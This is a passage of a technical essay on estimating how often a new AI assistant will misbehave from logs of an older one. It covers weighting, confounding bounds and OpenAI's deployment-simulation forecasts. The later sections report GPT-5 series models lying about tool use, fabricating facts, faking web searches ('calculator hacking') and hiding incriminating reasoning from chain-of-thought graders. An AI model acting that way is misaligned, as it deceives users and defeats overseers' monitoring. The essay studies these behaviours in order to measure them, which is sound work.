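*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) reports that the combined estimator did better than existing techniques throughout an extensive set of comparisons. But correct weights make the estimate right only on average, and a single estimate can still be far off. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024) notes that the doubly robust estimator uses the same ratios as plain weighting, so it too becomes very noisy when the two decision rules differ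 a lot.

### Replies that the logged model never gave

If the logged model had never given a B reply, there would be no B replies to count nine times. The harm rate after B replies could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the candidate's rate could be anything from 0.1% to 90.1%. The direct method would still produce a number, but it would depend entirely on how ĝ extrapolated. Overlap rules out this case by requiring that the logged model sometimes did each thing the candidate might do. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of theoretical guarantees, concludes that poor coverage in the logs can make a guarantee useless even when the problem is otherwise simple.

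Overlap can also be too small to be useful. Bottou and colleagues discard records whose weights exceed a limit, which they set at the fifth-largest weight in the data, and then calculate how much the discarded records could change the estimate. The weights in a complete sample average about 1, so any shortfall measures how much of the new system's behavior is missing. Suppose the charity set the limit at 5 and so discarded every B reply. The remaining weights would average 0.1, so the charity would have no evidence left about 90% of the candidate's replies, and its estimate would become a range from 0.1% to 90.1%.

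The team therefore reports two margins of error. The first reflects sample size and shrinks as more logs of the same kind arrive. The second reflects poor coverage, and if it is large, the practical remedy is to change how the system collects data, for instance by randomizing more widely. A helpline can do this only within limits, because it should not give people harmful advice at random to learn its effects.

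### Why long conversations defeat the weights

When harm depends on a whole conversation, the weight of a conversation is the product of the weights of its replies. Over five turns of the A-or-B example, the mean squared weight is 8.11⁵, or about 35,100, so a million logged conversations carry as much information as about 28 conversations with the candidate. Over ten turns, the charity would need more than a billion logged conversations to get as much information as one conversation with the candidate.

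Most of the logged conversations contribute almost nothing to the estimate. About 59% of them consist of five A replies, and each of these has a weight of 1/59,049. Only about 10 in every million consist of five B replies, each with a weight of 59,049, but about 59% of the candidate's conversations will consist of five B replies.

*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proves that, under standard assumptions, the variance of such estimates grows exponentially with the number of steps, at a rate that depends on how much the two decision rules differ. It also proves that the weighted outcome of a single record shrinks toward zero as the record gets longer, even though the average over all possible records stays correct because extremely rare records have enormous weights. An evaluator with a limited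 sample will therefore usually get an estimate that is too low, which is dangerous when estimating a misbehavior rate. With six turns, there is about a 37% chance that a million logs will contain no conversation with six B replies, and the estimate will then leave out the candidate's most common kind of conversation.

A reply in the fifth turn cannot have caused harm in the second, so the evaluator can weight the harm in each turn using only the replies up to that point. This shortens the product for early turns, but the evaluator must still use the full product for harm in the last turn.

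Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, propose a larger change. Instead of weighting whole histories, they weight the situations in which each decision takes place:

weight of a turn = [d*(s) / d(s)] × [π*(a | s) / π(a | s)]

Here d(s) is the share of turns that the logged system spends in situation s, and d*(s) is that share for the new system. Statisticians call such weights marginalized. The paper illustrates them with an agent that moves around a ring of positions. Suppose the old rule moves it clockwise 90% of the time and the new rule moves it counterclockwise 90% of the time. The weights of whole paths vary enormously, but under either rule the agent visits every position equally often. The first ratio is therefore always 1, and each step needs just one small weight.

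Nobody has observed how often the new system visits each situation, so the first ratio has to come from the logs. The method searches for weights that satisfy a balance condition in every situation, meaning that the weighted flow into the situation must match its weight.

Marginalized weights can reduce variance greatly. Suppose that at the helpline a reply's harm depended only on that reply and the user's current mood, and that replies never changed anyone's mood. A million five-turn conversations would then supply five million separate replies, which would give about as much information as 600,000 replies from the candidate. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill show that if the ratios are bounded, the variance with marginalized weights grows only with the square of the number of steps. In short problems, marginalized weights can have higher variance than ordinary ones. In one two-step example with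 exactly correct ratios, the variance was 0.32 with marginalized weights and 0.23 with ordinary ones.

All of this depends on the Markov assumption, that the description of the situation contains everything about the past that affects the future. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the assumption can reduce the dependence on length from exponential to polynomial, but only where it is scientifically credible. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) notes that without the assumption, the variance of general-purpose methods, including doubly robust ones, usually grows exponentially.

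Conversation is a hard case because people remember what they have read. A label such as "calm" or "distressed" leaves out advice the user has already tried and rejected. Only the full conversation so far is certain to leave nothing out. But each full conversation can arise in only one way, so the ratio of visits equals the product of all the earlier weights, and the evaluator gains nothing by using it.

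### Small changes to the logged model

Lai and Wager (2026), in *Estimating Dynamic Marginal Policy Effects under Sequential Unconfoundedness*, avoid both the exponential growth and the Markov assumption by asking a narrower question. They estimate how fast the outcome would begin to change if the existing decision rule moved slightly in a chosen direction. With no discounting of later outcomes, their formula is:

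rate of change = Σₜ E[Hₜ × (total outcome from turn t onward)]

Hₜ is the proportional change in the probability of the recorded action per unit of movement. If the charity wants to shift the logged model slightly from A replies toward B replies, Hₜ is 1/0.1 = 10 for a B and −1/0.9 = −1.11 for an A. With one reply per conversation, the rate of change is the harm rate for B replies minus the harm rate for A replies, or 5% − 1% = 4%, so moving one percentage point of replies from A to B adds 0.04 percentage points to the overall harm rate. With more turns, the formula has more terms, but it never multiplies the weights of different turns together.

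Their estimator is also doubly robust, and they prove that its bias is a sum of products of two errors, as in the helpline table. They tested it on simulated data with a state hidden from the evaluator. With ten steps and 1,000 records, the typical error was 10.74 for the direct method, 1.67 for weighting and 1.01 for the combined method. With 5,000 records, the errors fell to 0.51, 0.64 and 0.42. With 1,000 records, the direct method's 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value, while the combined method's did 96% of the time.

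This suits a developer considering a slight adjustment. A new release usually changes the model more, and the rate of change can be a poor predictor of the effect of a large change. Suppose harm occurs only in conversations with five B replies. The logged model's harm rate is then 0.001%. For a model that gives B replies 90% of the time, extrapolating linearly from the rate of change predicts a harm rate of about 0.04%, but the true rate is 59%.

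### Attempts with language models

A real reply of 500 tokens is a sequence of 500 choices, so its weight is the product of 500 ratios. If the mean squared ratio were 1.05 per token, the mean squared weight of the whole reply would be about 4 × 10¹⁰, and a million logged replies would be worth far less than one reply from the candidate. At 1.01 per token, the million would be worth about 7,000, but the candidate would have to be nearly a copy of the logged model.

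*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested this on five versions of an assistant, using 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5's grades were the standard of quality. Importance weighting ranked pairs of versions correctly only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. One version was a clone of the logged model, so all its weights should have been 1, but its effective sample size was 26% of the logs because the probabilities computed for the recorded texts were unreliable.

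Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% to over 80%, but the rankings were still right only 47% of the time. Smoothing removes extreme weights but cannot supply evidence missing from the logs. For the versions that really differed from the logged model, only 19–49% of the logged replies resembled the new version's typical output. A high effective sample size therefore doesn't establish that the logs overlap with the new model's output.

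The direct method ranked 94% of pairs correctly. It generated new replies from each version, had a cheap AI judge score them, and adjusted the scores using GPT-5's grades on a small sample. Adding a weighted correction to make the method doubly robust did not improve the result. These figures measure agreement with GPT-5, so they are weak evidence of agreement with people. The adjustment was learned on the logged model's replies, and it badly overrated a version that the researchers had deliberately made unhelpful. They detected this error only by grading a sample of that version's replies.

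Another option is to weight simpler choices instead of the text. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) evaluates rules for choosing a health coach's tool and writing style. These choices appear many times in the logs, and at most 0.29% of the weights reached the study's limit of 50. The study treats each turn separately and does not claim to estimate long-term results without bias.

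This resembles weighting Bing's pages by the ads on them. Bottou and colleagues explain that such weighting works only if every causal path from the change to the outcome passes through the variable that determines the weights. This condition holds if the charity changes only how often its assistant chooses each style and the same model still writes the text. It fails if the charity replaces the model, because users will react to differences in wording that the style label does not capture.

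*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) matches replies by similarity of meaning rather than exact text. The method converts each prompt and reply into a list of numbers, so that similar texts lie close together, and weights the old model's human-graded replies to match the new model's replies as closely as possible. It then uses the weighted grades to correct the scores that a group of small AI judges gave to the new replies. In a test of estimating how often people would prefer GPT-4's replies to those of other models, the method was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 9 for the doubly robust estimator, 15 for a much larger AI judge used on its own, and 41 for importance weighting.

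The method assumes that the judges make similar errors on similar texts. That is plausible for general quality but less so for safety, where nearly identical sentences, such as "take two tablets" and "take twelve tablets", can differ greatly. The method also covers only single replies, and the researchers leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

### Running the candidate instead

Much of this difficulty comes from assuming that nobody can run the new decision rule. As Landesberg and Narayan point out, off-policy evaluation traditionally makes this assumption, but it is unnecessary for language models because a developer can easily run the candidate on recorded prefixes.

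Bottou and colleagues state that such a replay is enough when the evaluator knows every function on the causal path from the change to the measurement. If misbehavior means harmful advice in the reply, the path runs from the prefix through the candidate to the grader, and the developer has all of these. The developer therefore needs neither importance weights nor overlap, and can ignore the logged model's replies to the same prefixes.

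If harm means what happens to the user afterward, it also depends on how the user reacts. The charity could run the candidate and find that 90% of its replies are of type B, but it would still have to get the 5% harm rate after B replies from people's recorded reactions. Users' reactions also matter in a long conversation, even when the charity grades only the replies. The candidate's second reply depends on what the user writes after reading its first, and the log contains only what she wrote after reading a different one. In both cases, the charity lacks data on how users, and any tools, would respond to the candidate.

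A learned model can predict those missing responses. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) trains a model of the environment on logged runs and then simulates the new agent inside it, without importance weights. This is the direct method applied to a whole sequence, and it still depends on overlap. Only about 10 in every million of the helpline's logged conversations include a user's reaction to five B replies in a row. With importance weighting, a weight of 59,049 makes this lack of data obvious. In a simulation it is easy to miss, because the simulated user writes as fluently after five B replies as after five A replies.

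## Unrecorded causes in the logs, and bounds in place of estimates

Importance weights and learned models of users both rely on the logs containing everything relevant that influenced the logged model's replies. A hidden confounder is an unrecorded factor that influenced both a reply and what happened afterward. Taufiq gives the example of a drug that makes patients gain weight if they have a certain enzyme and has no effect on anyone else. Doctors who have seen lab results prescribe it only to patients with the enzyme, but the research data omit the lab results. An analyst finds that patients who took the drug gained weight, and predicts that the general population would too if they took it. Collecting more records of the same kind would not reveal her mistake, because none of them would show who has the enzyme.

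### When hidden traits cause no bias

Users' distress affects how the helpline's conversations go, and the logs don't record it. But it is a confounder only if it also influenced the assistant's replies other than through the recorded text. Unlike the doctors, who had seen the lab results, an assistant that reads only the conversation has no information about the user that is missing from the log.

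Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 users are distressed and the rest are routine. The first message is "I can't sleep" for 300 of the distressed users (30%) and 180 of the routine ones (2%), so 62.5% of the users who send it are distressed. If the logged model suggests a breathing exercise to half of the users who send it, 150 distressed users and 90 routine ones get the suggestion. A candidate model that suggested the exercise to one in ten would reach 30 distressed users and 18 routine ones. With either model, 62.5% of the users who get the suggestion are distressed.

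In general, write k for a user's hidden traits. By Bayes' rule, their probability after the history hₜ is:

P(k | hₜ) ∝ P(k) × ∏ₛ P(uₛ | hₛ₋₁, k) × ∏ₛ π(aₛ | hₛ₋₁, uₛ)

The last product does not contain k, so it cancels when the evaluator scales the probabilities to add up to 1. The probability of the next message is then:

P(uₜ₊₁ | hₜ) = Σₖ P(k | hₜ) × P(uₜ₊₁ | hₜ, k)

This formula does not depend on π, so what the developer learns about users from the logged model's conversations also holds for the candidate model's, at least for histories that appear in the logs.

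Now suppose the logged model could read case files that the logs omit, and suggested the exercise to 20% of the distressed users and 80% of the routine ones. Those who received the suggestion were 60 distressed users and 144 routine ones, so only 29% were distressed. If 40% of distressed users respond to the suggestion by saying they are in danger, and routine users never do, this response follows 12% of the suggestions in the logs. It would follow 25% of the suggestions made by a candidate that cannot see the case files. The logged model's term is now π(aₛ | hₛ₋₁, uₛ, k), which does not cancel.

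*Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a door with two buttons and a light. The light is red 60% of the time and green otherwise. Button A opens the door when the light is red, and button B when it is green. Records of colorblind people show A working 60% of the time and B 40%, which is correct for anyone who cannot see the color. But if the records come from someone who sees the color and always presses the right button, both buttons appear to work every time. Recording the color would recover the correct figures only if this person sometimes pressed the wrong button, because otherwise the records never show what A does under a green light or B under a red one.

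The cancellation also requires the full history. Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, points out that when a hidden state persists, many estimators are biased even on data from a randomized trial, because the current observation omits some of what earlier events revealed about that state. Reducing conversations to mood labels can therefore introduce a bias that using the full text would have avoided.

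### What the logs leave out

Real services often violate the assumption that the assistant knows only what the log contains. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) analyzes services where users choose their own model. A reader who likes short summaries may pick a model known for them and then rate it highly. The difficulty of a programming project may affect both which coding assistant a developer uses and whether the assistant's code works. The logs of two such models come from different groups of people, so comparing the logs does not show which model is better.

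Memory can have the same effect as the case files. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, 2025) shows that one model can answer the same question very differently in two users' sessions. If the log omits the stored facts that personalized the answers, those facts are potential confounders. Unrecorded system prompts are also potential confounders, because a crisis service and an online shop give their assistants different instructions and attract different people. An agent's tools can also reveal facts that affect both the agent's actions and their results, such as a user's past bookings or the state of a code repository.

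Some services use a router to send risky conversations to a separate model. If the router reads only the recorded text, the evaluator can treat the router and its models as one logged model, and the cancellation still works. The cancellation fails if the router also uses unrecorded warnings on the user's account. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) notes that even automated systems at technology companies depend on features that nobody logs.

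Conversations from users who opt out of data use are missing from the logs entirely. If people with suicidal thoughts opt out more often, the logged population is at lower risk than the one the candidate will serve. If people opt out or delete conversations after a bad reply, the logs also understate how often bad replies lead to harm. Privacy measures can remove information from the remaining conversations too. Williams and colleagues start from de-identified conversations, and a deleted detail may have affected the logged model's reply.

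Developers can record many of the causes missing from their logs by adding memory, system prompts, tool results and routing signals, as far as privacy allows. But they cannot record why a user preferred one model to another.

### Bounds that assume nothing about users

If a confounder is unrecorded, the evaluator can still calculate which answers the data rule out. This approach, called partial identification, gives a range instead of a single estimate.

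Suppose the helpline lets users choose between two models, 30% choose the new one, and 2% of those users come to harm. The charity wants to know what the harm rate would be if everyone used the new model. The users who chose it contribute 0.3 × 2% = 0.6 percentage points to that rate. The charity has no data on how the other 70% would have fared with it, so they could contribute anything from 0 to 70 points. The rate is therefore between 0.6% and 70.6%. With more conversations, the charity could estimate these two limits more precisely, but the gap between them would not shrink.

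The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990. They need no assumptions about why people chose as they did, but they cannot show which of two models is safer. If 3% of the old model's users were harmed, the harm rate if everyone had used it would be between 2.1% and 32.1%. The new model could be anywhere from 31.5 percentage points better to 68.5 points worse. With two models, the range for this difference is always 100 points wide and includes zero. For this reason, Namkoong and colleagues call Manski's bounds too conservative for choosing between actions.

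### Limiting the influence of the hidden factor

The harm rate could reach 70.6% only if the new model would have harmed everyone who avoided it. A sensitivity model excludes such extremes by capping how strongly hidden traits can affect a choice. In a common version, the cap Γ applies to the odds, meaning the chance of choosing the new model divided by the chance of not choosing it. Each user's odds must be between 1/Γ and Γ times the average odds.

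At the helpline, the average odds of choosing the new model are 3 to 7. With Γ = 2, a user's chance of choosing it can be as low as 18% or as high as 46%. People with an 18% chance are underrepresented among the new model's users, so each counts as 1.7 people (30/17.6). People with a 46% chance each count as 0.65. In the worst case, everyone who came to harm had an 18% chance, and the harm rate for the whole population is 1.7 × 2% = 3.4%. In the best case, they all had a 46% chance, and the rate is 0.65 × 2% = 1.3%.

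| Cap Γ | A user's chance of choosing the new model | Harm rate if everyone had it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden influence) | 30% | 2% |
| 2 | 18% to 46% | 1.3% to 3.4% |
| 5 | 8% to 68% | 0.9% to 7.6% |
| 10 | 4% to 81% | 0.7% to 14.6% |
| No cap | 0% to 100% | 0.6% to 70.6% |

Γ is hard to choose because, as Taufiq notes, observational data alone may not be enough to verify it. Namkoong and colleagues suggest consulting the people who made the original decisions. They also report the value of Γ at which a conclusion would change, known as the design sensitivity. If the charity's limit is a harm rate of 5%, the new model stays within it for any Γ up to about 3.1. The trustees can then discuss whether some hidden trait might triple a person's odds of choosing the new model, which is easier to judge than the harm rate itself.

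### Hidden factors that last

A user chooses a model once, but unlogged memory can influence every reply. Namkoong and colleagues use a simple example to show how quickly the resulting bias can grow. In helpline terms, suppose half of all users will come to harm whatever the assistant writes. Using information missing from the logs, the logged model gives these users advice with probability 2/3 at each turn, and gives it to the others with probability 1/3. For a single reply, this is only Γ = 2 by the measure in the table. Of the users who receive advice in one turn, 67% come to harm, compared with 97% of those who receive it five times in a row and 99.9% of those who receive it ten times. Advice has no effect in this example, so a candidate that always gave it would have a harm rate of 50%, but an estimate from the logs would be nearly 100%.

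To address this, they assume that the hidden factor influenced only one decision, at a known time. They apply this assumption to simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors may base the first decision about antibiotics on conditions missing from the records, such as undiagnosed heart failure, but then follow standard protocols based on recorded measurements. They estimate the worst average outcome that the cap allows by fitting a regression that penalizes errors in one direction Γ times as heavily as errors in the other.

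In a simulation with a hidden factor of strength 5, the method could show that early antibiotics were better for any cap up to 5.6. A cruder method, which multiplies or divides each weighted outcome by Γ, could show this only up to 1.75. These values of Γ compare users with each other instead of with the average, so they are larger than the table's for the same influence. In a second simulation, of treatments to help children with autism speak, the standard estimate ranked the worse treatment higher, and the bounds correctly showed that hidden confounding could explain the result.

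A user's choice of model at the start of a conversation fits this assumption fairly well if the logs contain everything the model reads afterward, but memory that shapes every reply does not. In the study, estimation also became difficult beyond ten steps because of poor overlap.

In *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Kallus and Zhou (2020) allow confounding at every step of an endless process. They use marginalized weights, which compare how often the old and new systems visit each situation. With a hidden confounder, many sets of weights fit both the data and the assumed cap on confounding, so they search for the sets that give the lowest and highest results. They prove that these bounds are sharp, meaning every value between them is possible under the assumptions. In a small grid world with a hidden wind, the estimated bounds converged as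 the data grew.

The method requires that past actions do not influence the hidden factor. Kallus and Zhou warn that without such a restriction, bounds may have to be "exponentially conservative". For example, if Γ is 2 and a conversation has ten replies that each had a 30% chance, its correct weight could be anywhere from 1/74 to 202 times the calculated weight.

Bruns-Smith assumes that the hidden factor takes a fresh, independent value at every step. He also caps how much it can affect what happens next, because a factor that affects choices but not results causes no bias. In one 20-step test problem, the old decision rule scored −18.2 and the new one about −15.7. With confounding in the first step only, his worst-case score for the new rule was −16.0, still better than the old rule's score. The method of Namkoong and colleagues, which allows the hidden factor to persist, gave −64.5. The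 gap was partly because the two methods define Γ differently, but the Namkoong bound was still unusable when he gave both methods the same value of Γ.

Persistent factors are harder for two reasons. First, a persistent factor pushes successive decisions in the same direction, as in the advice example, whereas one that changes at random pushes them in different directions. Second, the evaluator can predict the next step from the current observation alone if the factor changes at random, but not if it persists, because every earlier action is then evidence about it. Kallus and Zhou say that their assumption also covers traits fixed from the start, but Bruns-Smith treats these as a separate and much harder problem. The helpline faces this harder problem because a user who is in danger in the first turn is usually still in danger in the fifth.

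### Using proxies for the hidden factor

Sometimes the logs contain traces of the hidden factor. Suppose users fill in a form that the assistant never sees, and 80% of distressed users tick a box marked "I feel unsafe", compared with 20% of routine users. After a breathing exercise, 10% of distressed users come to harm and no routine users do. If one user in ten is distressed, giving everyone the exercise would harm 1% of users. The charity cannot calculate this directly because it doesn't know which users are distressed.

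Shi, Uehara and colleagues (2021) solve this kind of problem with bridge functions in *A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation*. A bridge function assigns a number to each answer on the form so that the average for each kind of user equals their harm rate. Here the numbers are 13.3% for a ticked box and −3.3% for an empty one. Distressed users average 0.8 × 13.3% − 0.2 × 3.3% = 10%, and routine users average zero. Since 26% of all users tick the box, the average over everyone is 1%, the correct overall harm rate.

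To find these numbers without knowing who is distressed, the charity needs a second proxy, such as an answer from an earlier survey. It groups the users who received the exercise by their survey answers, then chooses the numbers so that their average within each group matches that group's observed harm rate.

In a test with 10,000 simulated runs, the true value was 4.94. The proxy method gave 5.01, and an estimate that ignored the hidden state gave 7.0. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) uses proxies in a similar way to correct rewards learned from confounded data.

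The proxies must contain enough information about the hidden factor. A yes-or-no answer cannot separate three kinds of user. If 55% of distressed users and 45% of routine users ticked the box, the numbers would have to be 55% and −45%, which would greatly magnify any noise. The proxies must also not have directly affected the logged model's replies. This rules out the user's own messages, the most obvious candidates, because the model received them as input before it replied.

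### Whether wide bounds are useful

The width of bounds is arguably a finding in itself, although a common complaint is that bounds are too wide to support a decision. *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) describes the width as the uncertainty inherent in the structure of the problem. Steier advises evaluators who get a wide range to collect data that would resolve the confounding before they trust the result. If a developer reports a harm rate of 2% because a range of 0.6% to 70.6% looks useless, the developer is assuming that the people who avoided the new model are just like those who chose it.

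The reply is right about sharp bounds, but other bounds can be wide because the method is poor. In the sepsis simulation, the conclusion failed at 1.75 under the crude method but held up to 5.6 under the better one, with the same data. Narrow bounds need checking too, because they may be narrow due to a low cap that nobody can verify. How narrow a range has to be depends on the decision. A range of 1.3% to 3.4% is good enough if the limit is 5%, but not if it is 2%.

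### What random assignment would settle

If the charity assigned models at random, hidden traits could no longer influence who got which model. The new model's users would be a random sample of all users, so their harm rate would estimate the rate for the whole population without a cap or a proxy. The same applies to safety routing if the random assignment overrides the router.

Jin and Syrgkanis show that the experiment can be small if the developer can also rerun its models. They use the experiment to learn how people rate a given reply to a given prompt, then predict ratings for the replies that each model generates to recorded prompts. They prove that the experiment and the generated replies are enough to identify each model's average rating. The large log of users' own choices isn't needed for this, though it can reduce estimation error.

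They tested this on news summaries, with simulated users who chose their own models, and measured how far the recommended models fell short of the best choice on a scale from 0 to 1. With 20 randomized ratings alone, the shortfall was 0.0170. The best method that added 2,000 logged ratings reduced it to 0.0128. With 200 randomized ratings alone, the result was slightly better, at 0.0121.

The proof covers single replies from models included in the experiment and assumes that the developer has recorded everything the models read. The reasoning seems to extend to an unreleased candidate whose replies resemble those in the experiment, but not to a candidate that writes something new. The proof does not cover conversations of several turns.

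Randomizing model versions also leaves some confounding inside each version's logs. If both versions use unlogged memory, the trial still compares their harm rates fairly, but their replies depend on hidden facts about users. A user model learned from those conversations would be biased in the same way as one learned from the assistant with case files. To prevent this, the developer has to log the memory or, within safe limits, randomize individual replies.

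Users can also change what they ask for once they have seen what a model can do. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows that a randomized trial then compares two models on different prompts, and may rank them differently from a test that gives both models the same prompts. The trial still measures what happens when people use each model. But if the new model's harm rate is higher, the charity cannot tell from that rate alone whether the model gives worse replies or users have begun to trust it with harder problems.

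## Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

When a grader can recognize misbehavior from the reply alone, it is enough to run the candidate model on recorded conversation prefixes, as long as the replay includes everything the model will read after release. For example, if the model will also read stored facts about each user, a replay without those facts tests it under conditions that differ from deployment.

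Williams and colleagues at OpenAI call this method deployment simulation, and they have compared its forecasts with what happened after release. Three of them described a precursor in December 2025, in *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*. The deployment simulation study refined the earlier paper's categories of misaligned behavior.

### The procedure

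The method has five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the logged model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and deletes the rest.
2. The candidate writes the next reply, in an environment that imitates the real product as closely as possible.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet.
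4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list and freezes a grader for each one. In this study, a grader is a fixed prompt that tells another model, GPT-5 Thinking, how to judge the last reply. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the two rates.

Freezing the graders ensures that a difference between forecast and outcome does not come from a new definition of misbehavior, but it does not make the graders accurate. To detect misaligned behavior, they also read the candidate's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. For example, they label a reply as "fabricated facts" if it presents information as true although the model's reasoning indicates that it is not. A grader can miss such cases if the model reasons less openly. According to OpenAI's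 *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought.

### What the forecast averages over

Write b\*(h) for the chance that the candidate misbehaves when it replies to prefix h. Let d(h) be the share of the logged model's replies that followed prefix h, and d\*(h) the same share for the candidate once it is in use. Then:

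forecast = Σₕ d(h) × b\*(h)

rate after release = Σₕ d\*(h) × b\*(h)

The developer takes d(h) from the old model's conversations, so the two rates are certain to match only if d and d\* are the same. If d and d\* differ, the rates match only if the errors happen to cancel.

First messages are the safest prefixes because no model wrote any part of them. If the same people write in and raise the same topics, d and d\* agree on these messages. The second prefix contains the old model's first reply and the user's reaction to it, and each further turn adds another reply and reaction.

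Suppose the helpline's logged model opens with a question in 90% of conversations and with advice in 10%, and the candidate does the reverse. Every conversation has two replies. The candidate misbehaves in 20 of every 10,000 first replies. It misbehaves in 30 of every 10,000 second replies that follow a question and 150 of every 10,000 that follow advice, because users ask about doses after getting advice.

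| Misbehavior per 10,000 replies | First reply | Second reply | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast from the logged model's prefixes | 20 | 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 150 = 42 | 31 |
| Rate after release | 20 | 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 150 = 138 | 79 |

The forecast exactly matches the true rate for first replies but is less than a third of the true rate for second replies. The charity could look for this problem by reporting first and second replies separately and checking how often the candidate's first replies differ in kind from the logged model's.

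Another drawback of later prefixes is that the candidate has to continue a conversation in which a different model wrote the assistant's turns. The candidate may imitate those turns, so cautious responses from the earlier model could make a candidate that usually behaves recklessly look better than it is.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that replaying a single reply may miss how users and models adapt to each other. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. This result is plausible for successive models from one family, which probably reply in similar ways, but it is weak evidence about a candidate as different as the one in the table.

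### Forecasts for the GPT-5 series

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. The rates describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic because the researchers left out users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, as well as temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files.

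They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven concerned content, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine were mostly forms of deception or evasion, such as inventing tool results. All were rare. GPT-5.4's rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies.

One competing forecast came from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a test set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. It was available for nine of the content categories. The other forecast was that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model.

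The simulation predicted the direction of large changes well. Over three successive releases, 13 of the rates covered by Challenging Prompts rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts for 7. Three of the six that Challenging Prompts missed were ties on extremist content, where no model had failed any prompt, so it could not detect a change. Excluding those three cases, the simulation was right on 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts on 7 out of 10.

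The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the resulting 92% as the method's overall accuracy. For the 14 smaller changes, however, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, so neither was much better than chance. Only 4 of the 13 large changes were for GPT-5.4, and the researchers predicted the other 9 retrospectively.

Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. Over 60 pairs of forecast and observed rates, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. This overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because some kinds of misbehavior are always a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for copying GPT-5.2's rates.

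These are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4:

| Incidents per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Saying it is in an evaluation | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

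The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 21 times too low and implied that the behavior would almost disappear, when it actually tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

The same behavior is also the best evidence that the audit in step 3 works. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that auditing a simulated release would have revealed it before the real one. They know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT over the period, so this evidence is limited to one fairly common behavior, found in hindsight.

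### Comparison with last release's rates

To compare forecasts formally, the researchers gave each one a score for every category:

score = −[r × log p + (1 − r) × log(1 − p)]

Here p is the forecast rate and r is the observed rate. Lower scores are better, and the best possible forecast is p = r. The simulation scored better than last release's rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The test gave a p-value of 0.66, which is no evidence that the simulation forecast the rates better.

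A few categories dominate that average because the score counts errors on common behaviors more heavily. The simulation lost most on fabricated facts and gained most on lying about tools. It would have had the better average without fabricated facts, so the overall result depends heavily on a category that is hard to measure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that removing personal details from conversations may cause false alarms in this category, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the category's grader as less precise.

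Williams and colleagues stress that the simulation came closer than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. It came closer in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. But nobody knows before release which rates will change, and selecting the categories that did change guarantees that the old rates look bad. The comparison is fairer as an argument that developers need warning of problems, which a forecast of no change can never give them. The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple.

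### The amended preregistration

On March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, the researchers filed a preregistration, a dated record of their forecasts and planned tests. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20. GPT-5.4 was in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the measured rates until the next day.

They found that they had calculated the Challenging Prompts forecasts wrongly and had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting these mistakes made both rivals stronger.

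| Forecasts | Better than last release's rates | Better than Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
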